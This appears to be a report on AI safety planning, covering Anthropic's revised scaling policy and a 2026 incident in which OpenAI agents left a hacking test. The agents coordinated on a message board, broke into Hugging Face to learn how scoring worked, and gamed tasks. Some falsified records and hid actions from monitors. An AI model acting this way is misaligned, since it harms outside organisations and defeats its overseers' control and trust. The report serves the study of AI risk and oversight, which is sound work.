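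Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessments. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop work, its staff had a reason to find that it hadn't. Silicon Valley Bank's managers had a similar reason to conclude that customers would keep their deposits there longer.

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. One example is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

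- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, have contained the risk. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

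Both conditions are hard to meet. The AI Futures Project estimated that the top American developer's lead in 2025 was two months at most, so clear evidence of a significant lead may be rare. The other condition fails if even one competitor is careless, and if all of them were careful, Anthropic would still have to know it.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

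### What critics said

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change mainly as a question of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, partly because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report that admits a high risk while defending the decision to go ahead will attract less attention than a pause would. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without becoming more open in return.

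They became more positive after studying the new version. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress. They also think it should do more to obtain stronger regulation, given its own argument that no company can solve the problem alone.

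Karnofsky defended the change on internet forums and received many critical replies. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that Anthropic had treated the lack of political will as beyond its control, although the company could influence it. The commenter wanted Anthropic's chief executive to say publicly that a worldwide pause was possible and desirable. In assumption-based planning terms, the complaint is that Anthropic watched an assumption fail when it could have tried to shape events. A defender of the company replied that publishing risks, inviting outside review and saying what the industry needs all encourage regulation. The two could both be right if Anthropic's shaping actions were real but too weak.

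Another commenter pointed to the financial interests of Anthropic's leaders and of Karnofsky, whose wife is the company's president. That is a good reason to want someone else to check their arguments, though the interests don't show that the arguments are wrong.

The comparison with Silicon Valley Bank is partly unfair to Anthropic. The bank changed an assumption after exceeding a limit, while Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the next one, published its reasons and kept the old versions available. However, Anthropic could see that it was approaching that limit, and the change removed the most expensive consequence of reaching it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic does not need agreement from anyone outside the company who relied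 on the promise.

### Which weaknesses people had seen

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, said after the change that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong asked where he had said so in advance. The same question applies to everyone who now finds the weaknesses obvious, and several documents help to answer it. One is a 2023 introduction to such policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of these policies, quotes the introduction in his post.

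| Date | Document | Weakness it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic's essay on its strategy | Races could lead to the release of untrustworthy AI, and too much caution could leave careful researchers far behind |
| 2023 | METR's introduction | Cautious developers could slow down while others rush forward |
| September 2023 | First version of Anthropic's policy | A reckless competitor could create an emergency in which Anthropic might loosen its limits |
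| October 2024 | Second version of the policy | A competitor could pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers |

The documents show that the people who designed these policies were aware of the assumption about competitors. METR suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if others had made the risk unacceptably high. The developer would first have to try everything else, including pressing for regulation, and then admit openly that its own work was no longer safe.

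However, the exception in Anthropic's first version was much narrower. Williams and Freund quote its example of "a clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Ordinary competitors who kept working would not have met that description. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore seems to have taken ordinary competition more seriously over time, or at least to have become more willing to write about it.

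The exception was also a hedging action, but it protected Anthropic's position more than it protected the public. Mengesha points out that the exception lets Anthropic relax its safeguards without adding any other protection against the danger. He proposes a public register in which developers, governments and others would record in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. Each could then see whether its plans depended on actions that nobody else intended to take.

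The evidence about government action is weaker, because much of it comes from accounts written in 2026. Anthropic now says it recognised from the start that it would probably need governments' help with the most demanding safeguards. Karnofsky says he hoped that voluntary policies would become a minimum standard for regulation, and that they might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak. He adds that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery.

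The assumption about thresholds comes closest to being a blind spot. Anthropic says the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and Karnofsky says it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. The 2023 essay had warned that danger might be hard to notice, but that is a different problem from suspecting a danger and being unable to prove it. By October 2024 Anthropic had learned enough to stop relying on tests chosen in advance, yet it kept the promise to pause for another 16 months.

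The effect of the promise on Anthropic's own judgement may also have been a blind spot. None of the documents in the table mentions that a company might avoid declaring a threshold crossed because doing so would be expensive, a risk that someone who had worked in a bank might have raised.

### Unseen and accepted assumptions

An unseen assumption is one that the planners do not know they are making. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book, also includes in this category assumptions that leaders have "forgotten" they were making. An accepted assumption is one that the planners know could fail but rely on anyway, because they think the plan is worth the risk.

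Dewar and colleagues also divide implicit assumptions into those that planners have not recognised and those that they have suppressed. The Army's planners had not recognised that they were assuming the Army would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. They had suppressed the assumption that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years, which an army would rather not discuss. Dewar and colleagues recommend reviewing suppressed assumptions occasionally, in private if necessary.

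People who rely on a plan may not see an assumption that its writers accepted. One commenter on LessWrong said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, but he did not remember any of them saying that it depended on what other companies did. Another thought that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples, but he accepted that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

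These readers needed a different list of assumptions from Anthropic's. If someone took a job there because the company had promised to stop when its models became too dangerous, her plan depended on Anthropic not rewriting the policy. The policy had always allowed revisions, so she could have found this assumption by asking who could change the promise and why they might want to. The broader exception of October 2024 was a useful signpost for her.

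The remedy also depends on whether planners have overlooked an assumption or accepted it. Outsiders, interviews and scenarios can reveal an overlooked assumption. If the planners already know about it, another workshop may only repeat what they know, just as British officials heard about contact tracing in one exercise after another. They need a signpost, someone responsible for watching it, and a decision about what to do if it appears. Anthropic stated in its exception what it might do, but its staff and the public would have understood the promise better if the company had mentioned the exception whenever it mentioned the pause.

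### Partial pauses and a call to slow down

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and version 3.4 appeared on 8 July 2026. Later that month it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios.

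These pauses show that competing developers will sometimes stop work they consider dangerous, even without having promised to. They do not show that the original promise would have worked, because they covered only some of the companies' work and lasted weeks, whereas Karnofsky feared the old policy could require a pause of years. The evidence behind these pauses was much clearer than in the debate over biological weapons, since the question was whether a model had broken into another organisation. A developer could therefore use such incidents as signposts and decide beforehand which work to stop when one occurs.

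On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to control the pace and promised to match that commitment.

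Amodei was asking for the cooperation that Anthropic had hoped its earlier policy would encourage. Altman's reply was a good sign. But OpenAI had also adopted a safety policy soon after Anthropic did in 2023, and Anthropic still concluded that it could not count on competitors to pause. A stronger signpost would be a developer delaying an important model because its outside evaluators objected, even though a competitor was ready to release its own.

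## AI agents that left their tests in 2026 and why developers missed the risk

Anthropic's promise to pause depended on tests showing when a model had become dangerous, and those tests also need to be safe to run. To learn whether a model can do something harmful, a developer asks it to try. The developer makes the model an agent by giving it a computer, a goal and the freedom to choose its own steps. The developer separates that computer from the outside world and assumes that the agent will affect only the test environment.

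Developers depend on this assumption because they switch off many safeguards during tests to measure the most a model can do. It is especially likely to fail in hacking tests, where they rely on computer security to contain a model while testing whether it can defeat computer security. They have less reason to trust that containment as the model's performance improves.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

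### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI described the events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report, both published on 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this late in the month, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered |
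| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test took control of a shared internal service | Staff traced a security alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
| 4–7 July | Their activity put the service out of action | Staff closed the gaps they had found and resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect the attack |
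| 13–19 July | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research network | An alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, though some others refused.

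The agents were trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were produced, so the agents had nothing to gain from the attack.

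Other developers had similar failures, including the break-ins by Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested California's figure, and some of METR's cases may be minor, but the Hugging Face attack was clearly not an isolated accident.

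### Who had named the danger

OpenAI had listed several parts of the danger 15 months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards among the abilities that could lead to severe harm, but OpenAI classed them as subjects for research. It reserved its established tests and safeguards for three other categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Among other things, a risk had to be measurable to qualify for these. This rule makes a safety programme easier to run, but it gives the least protection against dangers that nobody has learned to measure.

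OpenAI's policies also focused on products. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The model that led the attack was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release.

Scenario writers had described other parts of the risk. In "Plateau", agents trick the software that grades them, and in *AI 2027* a developer cannot tell whether its best model shares its goals. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems cheat on their tasks. In OpenAI's example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

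OpenAI had also planned for part of what happened. In its technical report, OpenAI says its controls were meant to prevent unauthorised network activity and reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". It already had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents. It seems to have expected a single agent to visit a forbidden website, rather than hundreds of agents working together to attack another company.

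A reverse stress test could have brought these parts together. If OpenAI had held one on 7 July, it could have started from an imagined telephone call in which another company reported that OpenAI's agents were inside its network. The participants would have had to explain why an agent would leave its test, how it could get out, and why nobody stopped it. An agent might plausibly leave because its task was impossible. Agents had already found a way out in May, and OpenAI was not using its best monitoring on these tests. The team might well have decided to wait until that monitoring was in place.

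Scenario analysis would probably not have predicted the scale of the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had wrong at the start. She had not expected so many agents, that some would risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or that they would try to falsify the records of what they had done. Her surprise shows how hard these details were to foresee, but she already knew that agents had escaped, so it does not show that nobody could have questioned the barrier.

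One reader of her post asked why OpenAI had not used computers that weren't connected to anything else. OpenAI says some tests needed outside software, so it had balanced security against usefulness. By November it had changed that balance. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company should not rely on isolated test environments alone, and that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

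### Plans that depend on prevention

Mengesha, who proposed the public register of planned responses, describes a wider "robustness gap" in AI governance. He argues that developers' safety policies "implicitly assume that preventative measures will succeed". The policies specify when a company must add safeguards or hold back a model, but give much less guidance on what anyone should do once a safeguard has failed. For example, he found no explicit triggers or procedures for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself.

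Prevention also has to work far more often than people tend to assume. If each agent has a small chance *p* of getting out, and *n* agents act independently, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If 20,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of escaping their test, the chance of at least one escape would be about 86 per cent. The one in 10,000 figure is invented, and the actual agents were not independent, because those that found a way out told the others. A developer that considers each test separately will therefore underestimate both the chance of an escape and its size.

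OpenAI meant to keep its agents away from the internet and from one another, but the agents used the same internal service to get past both restrictions. The two failures had a common cause, as did the water agency's three dangerous conditions.

Mengesha recommends robust decision making, the method RAND used for the water agency, to find where safety policies fail and how to adapt them. OpenAI's experience supports much of his argument. The company had a response plan, but after the attack it had to write clearer rules about when to report a concern and who may stop a test. The evidence is weaker on coordination between organisations, which concerns Mengesha most. Hugging Face and OpenAI might have exchanged findings sooner if they had agreed a procedure, but OpenAI would first have had to suspect its own agents.

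### Why insiders missed it

Sarma and colleagues warn that AI developers and forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. They want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future those institutions predict. OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures in the same year fit this explanation, but two companies can also make the same mistake separately.

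Developers can also get the same weakness from a shared supplier. The makers of OpenAI's hacking test accidentally included impossible tasks, so any other developer using the same version would have given its agents the same reason to cheat. A shared test can therefore expose many companies to the same danger, much as a shared recession scenario exposed banks.

Commercial pressure is another likely reason. Mengesha argues that a developer gains from moving fast, while the benefits of caution go mostly to others. Managers also have reason to resist precise rules about when to stop, which limit their freedom. California alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety. But OpenAI's report does not explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June, so outsiders cannot tell whether they felt pressure to keep going or misjudged the danger.

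OpenAI did not use monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and raise an alarm on these tests, although it already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. It had switched off safeguards that block hacking because they would have lowered the agents' scores, but that reason does not apply to monitors, which don't interfere with the agent. Monitoring requires expensive computing power, and OpenAI has since committed much more of it to monitoring.

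Outsiders lacked the information to correct these mistakes easily. Sarma and colleagues note that developers have the best data on how far AI is speeding up AI research. They also report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking, and the model it released was substantially different.

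METR investigated only the period OpenAI chose, which began on 26 June, so it did not examine the earlier warnings or how OpenAI had handled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions took account of the risk that developers would stop inviting outside investigators.

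People inside OpenAI did not share information well either. One team had seen agents communicating and using the internet in late May, and responders found the message board in late June, but the leaders in charge in July did not understand what those observations meant. By then, the containment assumption was a blind spot for only some people at OpenAI. Warnings at Silicon Valley Bank had reached a committee of the board, but at OpenAI they seem to have stopped much lower down.

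Finally, the models changed faster than the precautions. OpenAI had tested its barriers before using them, but the model that led the attack had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that helped produce that model. Cotra writes that six months earlier, in a typical known case of cheating, one agent altered a test or found an answer file. A safety review based on such cases would have been out of date by July.

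### What developers can say in their defence

OpenAI knows its systems better than any outsider, and it published the facts that make it look worst. Its staff reconstructed the warnings from May and June, which METR had not examined. It also gave METR more than a thousand records of what agents had done and thought, and METR called the company "very forthcoming".

OpenAI has continued to publish. In November it released measurements of its models' progress that could help competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, praised OpenAI's recent disclosures. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

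This is good evidence that developers can investigate a failure well once they know about it, but weaker evidence that they can find a mistaken assumption beforehand. OpenAI had named related risks in 2025 but still ran the tests in July without the monitoring it now requires.

### Pauses and rules for stopping

OpenAI's two-week pause in August gave staff time to strengthen their systems. On 20 September, another agent in training found a different gap and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

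A pause gives people time to look for hidden assumptions, but they tend to begin with the problems that caused the pause. A company could use some of that time for a premortem on the next test instead of spending all of it on repairs. Pauses are not always a response to a failure. Anthropic delayed training new advanced models for six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

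OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI acted on a test result despite the commercial cost, which shows that it took a warning seriously. But its staff were looking for known kinds of misbehaviour, so the decision doesn't show that they had found a new assumption.

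The new rules for stopping are more useful against surprises. When OpenAI's monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued unless somebody had a reason to stop it. OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Like the water agency's rule about its reserves, these measures can work even if nobody foresaw the cause, but they fail if no alarm sounds.

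### Writing down why a training run is safe

In September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

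Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case before it resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. It would have needed claims like these.

| Claim | Evidence available at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | They had done so in May, though staff had since closed the gaps they knew about |
| Agents cannot communicate with one another | Staff had seen their messages in May and June |
| Agents will stop if a task is impossible | In May an agent with an impossible task had tried to break into an internal service |
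| Staff will notice trouble quickly | Agents had controlled the service for over a week before staff took it offline |

An honest author who had gathered this evidence could hardly have signed a safety case. Writing one in July would therefore have been valuable, mostly because someone would have had to collect what different teams already knew.

A safety case cannot protect against a risk that nobody thinks to include. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this through a dissenting report, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague writes the report to look for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it. The head of safety, the chief scientist and the other senior reviewers can each veto the run. The dissenting report is a form of devil's advocacy and could reveal an unstated assumption, but its author works for the same company and may share its outlook. The guidelines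 also ask for monitoring that reliably catches known kinds of misbehaviour, so new kinds may go undetected.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face, however, began in an evaluation. A developer that required safety cases only for training could again protect one part of its work and overlook another.

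### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise of outside evaluators and said OpenAI's would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Task | Is it likely to find unknown assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Only in part, because it starts from four stated claims |
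| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Possibly, within that run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Yes, if the gap concerns those tests |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Possibly, if it finds behaviour that nobody was looking for |

Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and test, for example, the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo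 may say so.

Critics think this is much less than Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

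The events of May support the critics. An evaluator who could read internal messages in June might have found the team that had seen agents communicating, and asked whether anyone in charge knew. An evaluator limited to approved contacts would have depended on OpenAI to realise that this team had something important to say. The agreements are well suited to checking OpenAI's claims about its models, but to find assumptions that OpenAI does not know it is making, evaluators also need some freedom to talk to people without knowing in advance what they are looking for.

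METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. Such investigations would help other developers learn from a failure, but only after it had happened.

### Common limits and the next assumption

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers prove that their safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September. Common limits would reduce that disadvantage, because rivals would have to be careful too. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

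OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. With a better measure, a developer would know when to apply a safeguard but could still miss a mistaken assumption behind it.

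The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had already improved them using what it learned from the attack, so this does not show how well they would catch something new. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

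Developers are therefore replacing one load-bearing assumption, that the barrier will hold, with another, that they will see what an agent is doing. They could now choose a signpost that would show the new assumption is failing, such as an agent hiding an action that staff had expected a monitor to catch, and decide which tests they would stop if that happened.
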